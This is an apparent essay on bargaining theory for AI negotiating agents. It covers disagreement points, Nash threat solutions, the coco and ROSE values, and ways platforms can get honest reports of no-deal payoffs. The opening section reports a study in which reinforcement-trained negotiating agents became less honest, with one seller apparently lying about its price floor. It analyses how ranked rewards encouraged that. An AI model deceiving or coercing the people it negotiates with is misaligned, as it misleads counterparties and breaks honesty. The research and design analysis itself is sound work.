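Part of the measured fall in honesty may reflect tougher bargaining rather than more lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the trained agents' language stayed bland while their prices became extreme. In one example, a trained seller of salt said it was looking for a fair price that would benefit both sides and asked for $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. They traded at $6.50 in the second round. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty, the score for an outright lie about its price floor. The seller's first message contained no such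 lie. It may have lied in the second round, or the judge may have treated a greedy price as dishonest.

A harsher score for failure would have done very little to prevent the lost deals in this training set-up, because the researchers converted rewards to ranks. They ran each scenario 16 times, ranked the runs from worst to best, and trained the model towards the higher-ranked runs. A failed negotiation that scores 0 already ranks below every profitable deal, and lowering its score to −5 would only change how it ranks against loss-making deals. A deal that loses 20% of the surplus ranks below a failure that scores 0 but above one that scores −0.5, so a harsher score would have pushed the agent towards accepting losses.

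Miceli-Barone and colleagues repeated the buyer's training without ranks. Honesty still fell, by 0.30 with GRPO and 0.18 with CISPO, so the ranks increased the dishonesty but did not cause it. Without ranks, the size of the no-deal score does matter. The next table illustrates this with three example runs, which end in a deal worth 70% of the surplus, a deal worth 40%, and no deal. It shows how strongly training would favour each run after the usual scaling, which subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation.

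| Result of the run | With ranks, any no-deal score below 0.4 | Without ranks, no deal scores 0 | Without ranks, no deal scores −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal worth 70% | +1.22 | +1.16 | +0.76 |
| Deal worth 40% | 0 | +0.12 | +0.65 |
| No deal | −1.22 | −1.28 | −1.41 |

Training favours the better deal much more than the worse one when failing to agree scores 0, but favours both almost equally when it scores −5. With the −5 score, the agent would mainly learn to close deals and would have little reason to learn tactics that improve the terms, such as tough offers or misleading claims. It might still learn lies that help to close a deal, such as falsely claiming that a price is its final offer. Once the agent closes every deal, the score for failing to agree no longer affects the comparison and differences between deals count fully again, so any gain in honesty might not last to the end of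 training.

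## Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash bargaining solution requires a disagreement point. If a party holds a written offer from another firm, the other side cannot change what that offer pays, but often what each party gets after a breakdown depends on what the other then does. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, cite Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 distinction between fixed threats, where the situation determines what the parties get without an agreement, and variable threats, where each party can choose how to retaliate and can commit to doing so. With variable threats, anyone who sets a disagreement point has to decide how to assume the parties would behave after a breakdown.

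### One game for comparing the rules

In this invented example, a supplier and a customer negotiate a new contract worth 10 points, which they can divide in any way. If they fail to agree, their old arrangement continues, and each has two choices. The first number in each cell is the supplier's payoff and the second is the customer's.

| | Customer pays on time (L) | Customer pays late (R) |
|---|---|---|
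| Supplier keeps delivering (T) | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Supplier stops delivering (B) | 0, −6 | −1, −7 |

Whatever the other party does, the supplier earns more by delivering and the customer earns more by paying on time. If both act in their own interest, they get 3 points each. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

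Under the Nash bargaining solution, the supplier's share of the contract is

5 + (supplier's disagreement payoff − customer's disagreement payoff)/2,

and the customer gets the rest.

### The status quo and real alternatives

The obvious disagreement point is what the parties have now or could get elsewhere. If the supplier has been delivering and the customer has been paying on time, the disagreement point is (3, 3) and each gets 5 points. If another buyer then offers the supplier a contract worth 4, the disagreement point becomes (4, 3) and the split becomes 5.5 to 4.5. These payoffs reflect what the parties really stand to lose, and delivery records and written offers can often prove them.

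A party can exploit this rule by changing the status quo before the talks begin. If the supplier stops delivering a month beforehand, the status quo is (0, −6) and the rule gives the supplier 8 points. One remedy is to use the status quo on a date before either side knew it would be negotiating.

### The payoff each side can guarantee itself

A more cautious rule starts from each party's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff a hostile opponent could force on it if it responds as well as it can. The supplier's is 1 point, because it gets at least that much by delivering, even if the customer pays late. The customer's is −6, because it gets at least that much by paying on time.

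Minimax payoffs require no guess about what the other side would do after a breakdown. They also make a sensible floor, because a party that accepts less could do better alone, but they work badly as a disagreement point. Using (1, −6) gives the supplier 8.5 points and the customer 1.5, but no pair of choices produces payoffs of 1 and −6 together. The customer gets −6 only if the supplier stops delivering, and the supplier then gets 0, not 1. The minimax point therefore includes the harm the supplier could do but leaves out what the supplier would lose by doing it.

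### Nash's threat point

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations in which threats matter. Each party first chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution then determines the split. Both parties foresee this, so they choose threats for their effect on the split rather than for what they would earn if the talks failed.

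In the example, the supplier loses 3 points and the customer loses 9 if deliveries stop. The difference between their disagreement payoffs rises from 0 to 6, so the supplier's share rises from 5 to 8. The customer gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would have had if no new contract had been possible.

The customer can also threaten to pay late. If the supplier keeps delivering, the customer loses 1 point by paying late and the supplier loses 2, so the threat would raise the customer's share from 5 to 5.5. But once the supplier stops delivering, each side loses 1 point from late payment, which leaves the shares unchanged.

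Nash also supported this solution with axioms, which Treutlein (2023) reviews in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Under one of them, a party cannot become better off by losing some of its possible strategies. This is plausible if an extra option never hurts, but it also means that being able to stop deliveries must never leave the supplier worse off.

The theory depends on commitment. If the talks actually fail, stopping deliveries gives the supplier 0 points and continuing gives it 3, so it would prefer to drop the threat. A customer that knows this might call the bluff. Suppose the customer must accept or refuse an 8 to 2 split, and believes with probability c that the supplier will carry out the threat. Refusing is better if

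3 × (1 − c) − 6 × c > 2,

which requires c to be below 1/9. In a single negotiation, then, the customer should give in if it sees even a 12% chance that the supplier means it.

Treutlein notes that the threat point may be the wrong choice for bargaining between people, who often cannot credibly commit to acting against their own interests. A designer can more easily write such a commitment into software, but the other side still needs a reason to believe it is there. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is also much less of a problem when two parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

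### Deals that are worse than no negotiation

The customer in the example can pay the supplier to drop its threat, but threats can do the same damage where payments are impossible. In a game that Treutlein constructs, both players get 3 points in equilibrium. Player 2 has a move that lowers its own payoff by 1 point and player 1's by 6. If the disagreement point is based on this threat, the Nash bargaining solution gives 2.5 points to player 1 and 4.75 to player 2. Each would get 4 if the disagreement point were the equilibrium. Player 1 would therefore do better to stay out of the negotiation, provided that doing so also protects it from the threat.

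Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so a party should not accept a threat as the baseline for measuring its gains. He writes about cooperation between distant agents that cannot communicate, but his objection also applies to ordinary bargaining.

The case for refusing depends on what the supplier expects. If it knows that the customer always refuses, it has no reason to threaten, because threatening would get it 0 points instead of 5. If it has already committed to the threat without knowing this, it gets 0 and the customer gets −6. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed a softer policy of accepting unfair offers just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If the customer accepted the 8 to 2 split 60% of the time, the threatening supplier would average 4.8 points, slightly less than the 5 from bargaining fairly.

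Some AI agents would give in easily to threats. The GPT-5.1 sellers that Erdogan and colleagues tested accepted as little as 0.4% of the surplus when they would otherwise have received nothing. An agent that reasons this way would take 2 points rather than risk −6, so anyone who could make a credible threat against it would benefit.

### The coco value

When the parties can pay each other, there is a shortcut to Nash's threat solution. Kalai and Kalai call it the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value. It splits every pair of payoffs (a, b) into the average and the difference:

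(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

For the supplier and the customer, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the most that the two can earn together, 10 points, and divide it equally. Each gets 5.
2. Work out half the difference between the supplier's and the customer's payoffs for every outcome without a deal. It is 0 for TL, −0.5 for TR, and 3 for both BL and BR. Treat these numbers as a game in which the supplier wants the highest number and the customer the lowest. The supplier chooses B, and the result is 3.
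3. Add this result to the supplier's 5 points and subtract it from the customer's. They get 8 and 2.

Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions based on variable threats all give the same result as this formula when the two sides can pay each other and both know all the payoffs. The formula is also practical to compute, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game (*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, 2011).

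The coco value does not always depend on hostile behaviour. In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both choose the same place, they split the demand equally. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 to the beach. The coco value gives them $95 and $145, so seller 2 pays seller 1 $55 for staying away from the beach. Without an agreement, both would go to the beach out of self-interest and earn $50 and $100. Splitting the $90 gain over that equilibrium equally also gives $95 and $145, so neither seller gains from being able to threaten the other.

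It can also reward information. Suppose the beach has 200 customers on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one, both equally likely, and only seller 1 knows the forecast. The sellers can then earn $260 together on average, and the coco value gives them $115 and $145. The whole $20 increase goes to seller 1 for knowing the forecast. However, Kalai and Kalai's method for getting parties to share what they know works only for facts that both can check afterwards, such as the weather, so it would not work for a hidden reservation value.

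Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms, including efficiency and the condition that having more actions available never makes a party worse off. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, extend the approach to any number of parties and also take into account their ability to threaten one another.

### The case for an equilibrium fallback

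Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, mainly objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that if extra actions always help, inventing new ways to hurt people will help too. Under the coco value, if a party gains an action that it does not care about but the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. If the supplier gained a way to destroy 20 of the customer's points at no loss to itself, its share would rise from 8 points to 18. The contract is worth only 10 points, so the customer would have to give up 8 points of its own.

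Diffractor therefore rejects the axiom about extra actions and uses the game of chicken to show why. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If the first driver's car has never had a steering wheel, through no choice of his own, any sensible opponent swerves. If the first driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can expect him to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes the first driver worse off.

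The proposed alternative is to use an equilibrium as the disagreement point. Each party's fallback is then its best response to the other's, rather than a threat chosen to hurt the other side, so both parties are willing to do what they said they would if the talks fail. In the supplier game, the disagreement point is then (3, 3) and each party gets 5 points from the agreement, however much harm the supplier could do by stopping deliveries.

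Many games have several equilibria, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, coordinates the parties' choices and neither gains by ignoring it. These are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but there are usually even more of them.

Equilibria can also change abruptly. Suppose stopping deliveries to a customer that pays on time earned the supplier 2.99 points instead of 0. The equilibrium would still be (3, 3), and the supplier would get 5 points. If stopping earned 3.01 points, the supplier would prefer to stop, the equilibrium would become (3.01, −6), and the supplier would get about 9.5 points. A change of 0.02 in one payoff would move 4.5 points from the customer to the supplier. One reader pointed out in reply to Diffractor that parties therefore have a reason to change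 their preferences before they bargain. A person may find that difficult, but a designer could train an agent to prefer the harmful action.

With three or more parties, an equilibrium fallback can rule out a stable deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 points if each acts alone. Players 1 and 2 could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave player 3 with at most 5. No deal among all three gives player 3 its 15 points and also keeps players 1 and 2 from making their own deal. Treutlein suggests a different fallback: the best a player can get if the others choose, from the arrangements that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for that player. By that rule, player 3's disagreement payoff is 5. The rule takes into account that the others may cooperate without player 3, but not that they may make themselves worse off to hurt it.

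In another reply to Diffractor, a commenter proposed that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when talks break down. That is hard to observe between parties who usually agree. This may be easier with AI agents, because a designer can simulate many breakdowns and record what the agents do.

### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which aims to remove the reward for threats without the abrupt jumps of an equilibrium fallback. For two parties, it uses the Nash formula but sets each party's disagreement payoff to what that party could keep if it moved first and gave the other just enough to cooperate. The version here counts the new contract only as the total to divide, not as a move in the game.

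1. Let the supplier move first. If it delivers, the customer can get 3 points by looking after itself, and the two can get 6 together. The supplier has to leave the customer 3, so it keeps 3.
2. If the supplier stops delivering instead, the customer can get only −6, but the best joint total is also −6. The supplier keeps 0. Hurting the customer reduces what the supplier has to leave it, but reduces the joint total by more.
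3. The supplier's better result is 3, so this is its disagreement payoff.
4. Let the customer move first. If it pays on time, the joint total is 6 and the supplier can get 3 alone, which leaves the customer 3. If it pays late, the total is 3 and the supplier can get 1, which leaves the customer 2. Its disagreement payoff is therefore 3.
5. Divide the rest of the 10 points equally. Each party gets 3 + 4/2 = 5.

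If the supplier could destroy 20 of the customer's points without losing any of its own, it would now gain nothing by doing so. The joint total and the customer's payoff would both fall by 20, so the supplier would still keep 3. Small changes in payoffs also have small effects. If stopping deliveries to a customer that pays on time earned the supplier 3.01 points, its ROSE share would be about 5.01 instead of 9.5.

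The ROSE value still rewards some threats, because one party can harm the other for choosing particular replies. Suppose the supplier can only deliver, while the customer can place a normal order, which gives each party 3 points, or a large order, which gives the supplier 6 and the customer 1. The customer prefers the normal order, but if the supplier moves first, it can pay the customer 2 points to place the large one and keep 4. If the supplier can also make its service so bad that normal orders are worth nothing to the customer, the customer will choose the large order without being paid, and the supplier keeps all 6. Its share of a 10-point contract then rises from 5.5 to 6.5. Making the service even worse would not increase this share, because the supplier can never keep more than its own best payoff in the game.

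The ROSE value can also be hard to justify to the people it affects. It gives the hot-dog sellers $65 and $175, although neither has threatened the other and both the equilibrium fallback and the coco value give $95 and $145. Seller 2 gets more under ROSE because, if it moved first, it could go to the beach and keep $190 after paying seller 1 $10 to stay at the airport. That payment would be enough because seller 1 would earn $40 at the airport and $50 at the beach. Nobody has shown that the general version of the rule is the only one that meets a natural set of conditions.

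### When the disagreement point moves or is uncertain

Disagreement point monotonicity, an axiom Thomson studied in 1987, requires that if one party's disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes, that party does not end up with less. This seems fair, since a better alternative should not hurt its owner. The axiom also implies that if the parties always divide all 10 points and the customer's disagreement payoff falls, the customer's share cannot rise, so the supplier's share cannot fall. A rule that satisfies it can therefore never penalize the supplier for hurting the customer's fallback. To discourage threats, a designer has to keep deliberate harm out of the disagreement point, as the equilibrium fallback is meant to do.

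A disagreement point may also be uncertain when the parties negotiate, a problem Chun and Thomson studied in 1990. Suppose the supplier and customer will soon learn whether the fallback is (3, 3) or (0, −6), each with probability one half. If they wait, the supplier gets 5 or 8 points, an average of 6.5. If they agree now using the average fallback of (1.5, −1.5), the supplier also gets 6.5, and neither side gains by waiting.

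When the parties cannot pay each other, agreeing now and waiting to learn the fallback can give them different average payoffs. In Treutlein's two-player game, suppose the fallback is equally likely to be the equilibrium or the threat point. If the players wait to learn which it is, player 2 gets either 4 or 4.75 points, or 4.375 on average, and player 1 averages 3.25. If they agree now based on the average fallback, the Nash bargaining solution gives 4.25 to player 2 and 3.5 to player 1. Player 2 would therefore rather wait, and player 1 would rather settle now. A designer who expects to learn the true fallback soon should decide in advance whether the agents may delay.

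The disagreement point can also be random. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, Soileau (2008) considers talks in which a coin toss after a breakdown decides which party chooses the deal. The winner may not hurt the other party without gaining from it. If the parties are dividing 10 points, each would expect 5 from a breakdown, so they would agree on an equal split. Neither could improve its position by preparing a threat. But somebody would have to impose the deal on the loser of the toss, and a party with a good alternative elsewhere would refuse to take part.

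### Choosing a point in practice

The supplier's share of the same contract depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Disagreement point | Supplier's share | Customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, deliveries continuing | (3, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| Status quo, deliveries already stopped | (0, −6) | 8 | 2 |
| Minimax payoffs | (1, −6) | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Nash's threat point, coco value | (0, −6) | 8 | 2 |
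| Nash equilibrium | (3, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| ROSE value | (3, 3) | 5 | 5 |

Before choosing among these rules, a designer should find out whether either party can affect what the other gets if they fail to agree. If neither can, the minimax payoffs, the threat point, the equilibrium and the ROSE value all give the same disagreement point, which is each party's best alternative. This is true of two agents whose no-deal payoffs are fixed numbers that only the designer can change.

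If one party can worsen the other's fallback, it's worth checking whether that party would gain by doing so. Under Nash's threat theory, threatening a harmful move would raise a party's share by half the amount by which the other side's loss exceeds its own. If stopping deliveries would lose the other side 9 points and the party itself 3, the threat would add (9 − 3)/2 = 3 points to that party's share. Threatening to pay late would add (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

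Where such moves exist, the simplest protection is to rule them out before the talks start. The old contract could require deliveries and prompt payment for 90 days after a failed negotiation, which would fix the disagreement point at (3, 3). If that is impossible, an equilibrium fallback is the easiest rule to explain, but the ROSE value is safer when a small change in payoffs would shift the equilibrium. Another option is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies.

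The choice should also depend on whether anyone can verify the payoffs. The status quo needs only two numbers, and the parties may be able to prove both from records. The other rules need both parties' payoffs for every outcome of the game, eight numbers in this example, and a party can gain by misstating a payoff that only it knows. Which lies help depends on the rule. Under the coco value, a customer that understates its loss from a stoppage by 4 points gets 4 points of the contract instead of 2 if the supplier believes it. Under an equilibrium fallback or the ROSE value, the same lie gains nothing, because the damage from a stoppage does not affect the split.

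Finally, failure to agree can hurt people outside the negotiation. For example, the customer's own clients might lose 4 points. That loss doesn't affect the split under any bargaining rule unless somebody includes it in the parties' payoffs. If a platform deducts 2 points from each side for failing to agree, the disagreement point becomes (1, 1) and the split stays equal. Deducting all 4 points from the supplier instead would reduce its share of a deal from 5 points to 3.

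Outsiders sometimes benefit when talks fail. For example, if two sellers' agents are negotiating a common price, a deal would benefit both sellers at their customers' expense. Lowering the agents' payoff for failing to agree would raise their agreement rate and harm those customers.

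## Setting terms when each agent's no-deal payoff is private

Suppose a platform divides 100 points between two agents. It asks each agent for its no-deal payoff and applies the Nash formula to the answers. Each agent's no-deal payoff is either 0 or 40 points, with equal probability, and only that agent knows which. An agent gets 20 more points by claiming 40 than by claiming 0, whatever the other agent claims. Both therefore claim 40, and the platform gives each 50 points.

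The platform could have announced an equal split without asking the agents anything. To make the split depend on the agents' real alternatives, the platform needs a way to stop agents without an alternative from claiming one. The numerical examples below are illustrations unless they include a source.

### How agents misreport to a bargaining rule

In the 1990s, the AI researchers Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied this problem in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. They consider two agents that can save effort by working together. Each knows the other's goal and how much effort reaching it alone would take, but not how much the other values it. For example, two drivers at a junction can each see which way the other wants to turn, but not how much the other minds waiting. The agents declare what their goals are worth, and a rule based on the Nash solution divides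 the work. Understating a goal's worth is like overstating a no-deal payoff, because both make the agent seem to gain less from a deal.

Suppose each agent has a goal worth 10 units of effort that would take 6 units to reach alone, while reaching both goals together takes 8 in total. Honest agents do 4 units each. If agent 1 declares a worth of 6 and agent 2 is honest, agent 1 does 2 units and agent 2 does 6. Declaring less than 6 is risky, because agent 1 would then seem unwilling to pursue its goal alone, and the rule would let agent 2 make a final offer or work by itself. Both agents therefore declare 6 and do 4 units each, the same as if both had been honest.

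The lies do more harm if each goal is worth only 5 units, so that neither agent would pursue its goal alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two rules for this case. Under a strict rule, the talks end if both agents declare that their goals are worth less than the cost of working alone, so the agents miss a deal that would have gained each of them 1 unit. Under a tolerant rule, the talks continue, but agent 1 can declare that its goal is worth 3, do only 3 units of the work and take the whole gain of 2. If both agents try this, they reach no deal.

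Agents can also lie about their attitude to risk. Suppose the no-deal payoffs are 0, agent 1 cares only about its average number of points, and agent 2's satisfaction grows with the square root of its points. The Nash solution gives agent 1 about 67 points and agent 2 about 33. If agent 2 pretends to be indifferent to risk, it gets 50. Crawford and Varian studied such lies in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). According to Kıbrıs's summary of their result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002), each agent does best to appear as tolerant of risk as it can, whatever the other does. When dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

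With several goods, agents can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is always best. Kıbrıs shows that some of the resulting equilibria still give the agents what they would get by trading at market prices. In these equilibria, each agent declares a fixed rate at which it would exchange one good for another. He notes that a planner could require all reports to take this form.

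A designer may therefore decide to tolerate some lying. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2021) presents an automated negotiation between internet networks over carrying each other's traffic. Each network states how much it would gain, and the one with the larger stated gain pays the other half the difference. If both understate their gains by the same amount, the payment does not change, but if they understate too much, the agreement looks worthless and the talks fail.

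To limit that risk, a central service gives each network a list of permitted claims and works out which claim the network should make for each possible true gain. In simulations, the expected product of the two networks' gains was about 10% lower than if both had been honest. Scherrer and colleagues accept this loss partly because rules that ensure complete honesty often cancel good agreements. But their service has to estimate how large the gains are likely to be, and the 10% figure assumes that these estimates are correct.

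### Why a rule that always reaches a deal cannot reward private alternatives

When both parties know that a deal is worthwhile, the Myerson and Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, and a fixed split can secure agreement every time. But van Damme and Lang prove that if the two no-deal payoffs are independent, no rule can do all of the following:

- always reach an efficient deal
- make honest reports each party's best choice
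- give a party a higher expected payoff when its private no-deal payoff is higher.

If there is always a deal, an agent never receives its no-deal payoff, so its report affects its payoff only by changing its share. If reporting 40 led to a higher expected share than reporting 0, an agent whose no-deal payoff was 0 would report 40 too. Because the no-deal payoffs are independent, it faces the same mix of opponents as an agent whose no-deal payoff really is 40, so it would get the same higher share. Honest reporting therefore requires both reports to lead to the same expected share.

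van Damme and Lang illustrate this with two players who must decide which of them gets a dollar. They cannot split it, but they can agree on a lottery, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Suppose player 1 dislikes risk so much that she values a certain 25 cents as highly as a 45% chance of the dollar, while player 2 values it as highly as a 25% chance. If both knew this, the Nash solution would give player 1 a 60% chance of winning. Disliking risk helps her here because failing to agree is the safe outcome. But if attitudes to risk are private, anyone can claim to dislike risk. As long as both players are known to prefer a coin toss to failure, the only rule that treats them alike and always reaches a deal is a coin toss.

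This short proof does not work if the no-deal payoffs are correlated. For instance, if two agents compete for the same outside contract, usually only one of them will have it as an alternative. An agent without the contract then has good reason to believe the other's claim. Contrary to their own expectation, van Damme and Lang prove that a rule still cannot respond to alternatives in such cases if the frontier is straight, as it is when the parties divide points, and every combination of no-deal payoffs has some chance of occurring.

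The proof treats reporting as a game in which the shares always add up to 100, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each agent can choose its reports in a way that guarantees it a certain average share, and the two guaranteed shares add up to 100. Suppose both are 50. An agent must expect at least 50 from reporting honestly, whatever its alternative, or it would switch to the guaranteed method. If agent 1 expected more than 50 when it had a good alternative, its average over all its possible alternatives would be above 50, and agent 2's would be below 50. That is impossible, because agent 2 can guarantee itself 50. Every agent therefore expects exactly 50.

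If some combinations are impossible, a platform can sometimes discourage lying without losing any deals. Suppose exactly one agent always has an alternative worth 40, and the other has none. The platform can give 60 points to the agent that claims to have the alternative and 40 to the other, and refuse any deal if both or neither claim it. An agent without the alternative gets 40 by being honest and 0 by lying, because the other agent will also claim the alternative and the platform will refuse the deal. Honest agents never trigger the refusal, so the rule loses no deals.

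Now suppose there is a 1% chance that both agents have the alternative and a 1% chance that neither does. Honesty is still each agent's best choice, but the platform refuses a worthwhile deal in 2% of negotiations. Van Damme and Lang consider a rule that almost always reaches a deal just as unsatisfactory as any other inefficient rule, because the parties would want to make the worthwhile deals it refuses. A platform that can hold them to a refusal might reasonably accept failing 2% of the time, but it would need to know that the agents' alternatives are this strongly related.

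The result for correlated payoffs does not extend to three or more parties. It also fails for some curved frontiers, but still holds for them if one party has only two possible no-deal payoffs.

The theorem also weakens the usual advice to negotiators to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Disagreement point monotonicity supports that advice when both sides know the alternatives, but an improvement the other side doesn't know about may not affect the deal.

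### How many deals honesty costs

A platform that accepts that some negotiations will fail can let an agent support a claim about its no-deal payoff by taking a risk. Suppose agent 1's no-deal payoff is either 0 or 40 points and agent 2's is 0. The platform offers agent 1 a choice between a certain 50 points and a gamble that gives it 60 points with probability q and otherwise ends in no deal.

An agent without an alternative prefers the certain 50 if 60q is at most 50, so q must be no higher than 0.833. An agent with the alternative prefers the gamble if

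60q + 40(1 − q) ≥ 50,

so q must be at least 0.5. Any q between 0.5 and 0.833 separates the two kinds of agent, and at least 16.7% of the negotiations in which agent 1 has the alternative must fail. At that rate, the gamble is worth 56.7 points to agent 1, which is 6.7 more than the certain option. But agent 2 expects only 33.3 points instead of 50, so the two agents together lose 10.

The necessary failure rate depends on how much an agent without a good alternative would lose by gambling.

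| No-deal payoff of an agent without the good alternative | Lowest failure rate that keeps it honest |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
| 0 | 16.7% |
| −50 | 9.1% |

A worse no-deal payoff for the potential liar therefore reduces the average loss needed to secure honesty. But a penalty for everyone would not necessarily help. Suppose the platform deducted 50 points from agent 1 for every failure, whether or not it had the alternative, and nobody received those points. A failure rate of 9.1% would be enough to secure honesty, but each failure in which agent 1 had the alternative would now lose the two agents 110 points instead of 60, so the average loss would still be 10 points.

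The same reasoning limits how much any rule can reward an agent for having an alternative when the no-deal payoffs are independent. An agent without an alternative can copy the report of an agent that has one worth 40 points, and it gets the same result except that it ends up 40 points worse off when the talks fail. A rule that keeps agents honest can therefore give the agent with the alternative an extra payoff of at most 40 points times the failure rate. At a 2% failure rate, that is 0.8 points.

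The Nash formula gives an agent with the alternative a 20-point advantage. For a rule to match that advantage and keep reports honest, at least half of the negotiations with such agents would have to fail. A more generous rule might give every agent the same expected gain over its no-deal payoff. The advantage would then have to be the full 40 points, so an agent with the alternative could never make a deal. Van Damme and Lang prove that, when no-deal payoffs are independent, an equal-gains rule can lead to a deal only if both parties have their worst possible alternative.

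### Why the agents may undo a planned failure

When the gamble fails, agent 2 can infer that agent 1 has an alternative worth 40, because only agents with that alternative choose to gamble. Both know that a deal would still add 60 points to what they have, so they have good reason to resume negotiating. If they always agree afterward on 60 points for agent 1, gambling guarantees agent 1 that payoff and every agent chooses it. If they reach that deal after only half of the failures, the platform has to plan failures in 33% of these negotiations for 16.7% to end without a deal.

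van Damme and Lang argue that rational parties may reject a rule from the start if they expect to undo its results. They therefore consider it essential that a rule always reaches a deal if the parties can renegotiate, even though its terms then cannot respond to private alternatives.

A platform can program its agents to stop negotiating after a failure, but their principals may contact each other elsewhere. Planned failures are more credible when the opportunity will soon disappear, as with an advertising slot that is about to air.

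Controlling what the parties learn may also help. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2009) models disputes in which the parties have private information and may end up in conflict. It finds that mediators who can only make recommendations do as well as arbitrators who can enforce settlements. Mediators do this by keeping each party from being certain that its opponent is weak. In the 50-or-gamble example, hiding agent 1's choice would not be enough, because the failure itself reveals it.

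### Choosing between a fixed split, checks and planned failures

The simplest option is a fixed split that gives each party more than its best possible alternative. If agent 1's alternative is worth at most 60 points and agent 2's at most 30, a split of 65 to 35 always works. The agents make no claims, so they have nothing to lie about and can keep their alternatives secret. But because the split has to satisfy even an agent with the best possible alternative, a buyer who wants to agree with every seller must pay many of them more than the minimum they would accept.

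Sometimes no fixed split will satisfy everyone. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* finds that uncertainty about the other side's cost of war may do relatively little harm to peace negotiations, but uncertainty about its strength makes a peaceful agreement much harder to guarantee. The same problem could affect AI agents that negotiate legal settlements. Suppose two parties are in a lawsuit over 100 points, and each would pay 10 points in legal fees if it went to trial. A party with strong evidence wins 80% of the time against a weak opponent and 50% against a strong one, and either kind is equally likely. It therefore expects 65 − 10 = 55 points from going to court. If both sides have strong evidence, each wants at least 55 points and no split of the 100 points satisfies both, even though a trial would give them an average of only 40 each.

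The platform can also check the claims. If only an agent with a real offer can prove that it has one, an agent without an offer cannot copy its report, and the theorem does not apply. The platform can then use the Nash formula without losing any deals.

The platform can deter lying without checking every claim. Suppose agent 1 gets 60 points if it claims an alternative worth 40 and 50 points if it doesn't, but gets no deal if a check exposes a false claim. An agent without an alternative then has no reason to lie if the platform randomly checks at least 16.7% of claims. The 50-or-gamble example needs the same rate of planned failures, which lose an average of 10 points for each agent that has the alternative. Honest agents pass random checks and lose nothing, so checks are better unless a single check costs more than 60 points.

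The next table compares the rules when half of the agents in the role of agent 1 have an alternative worth 40, checks are free and accurate, and agents do not renegotiate. Every case has an agreement zone.

| Rule | Agent 1 with the alternative | Agent 1 without it | Agent 2, on average | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points for every agent 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 60 for anyone who claims the alternative, no checks | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100% |
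| 60 for a claim, with random checks | 60 | 50 | 45 | 100% |
| 50 for certain or a gamble on 60 | 56.7 | 50 | 41.7 | 91.7% |

A platform that only wants agents to reach deals and be honest should choose the fixed split. Rewarding agents for having alternatives makes more sense if those agents would otherwise go elsewhere. In that case, random checks are better for both agents than the gamble.

Refusing a deal to an exposed liar has the same weakness as a planned failure, because both agents would still gain from a deal and so have a reason to renegotiate. The platform can instead give the liar a poor deal worth 20 points, which leaves nothing to renegotiate. The liar then loses less than under a refusal, so the platform has to check 25% of claims instead of 16.7%. If agents can forge offers well enough to pass half the checks, it has to check 50%.

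Accurate checks can create a different kind of waste by rewarding agents for getting outside offers they never intend to accept. Under the Nash formula, a provable offer worth 40 points adds 20 to an agent's share. If getting such an offer lowers an agent's payoff by 10 points, each agent still gains by getting one, whatever the other does. When both do, the split stays equal and each is 10 points worse off than if neither had. AI agents may be able to request offers with very little effort, in which case much of the burden would fall on the outside firms that prepare them. A platform can discourage this by counting only offers that an agent had before it knew it would be negotiating.

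## Making failure less harmful without changing the bargain

Making a failed negotiation less harmful gives agents less to lose by holding out, so they may fail to agree more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 50 points to each agent and failure is worth −50.

| No-deal payoff of each agent | Failure rate | Expected payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10% | 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 50 = 40 |
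| 0 | 25% | 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 × 50 = 45 |

Raising the payoff for failure from -50 to 0 helps here only if the failure rate stays below 20%. The best result, 45 points, requires agents to bargain as if they would still lose 50 points for failing to agree.

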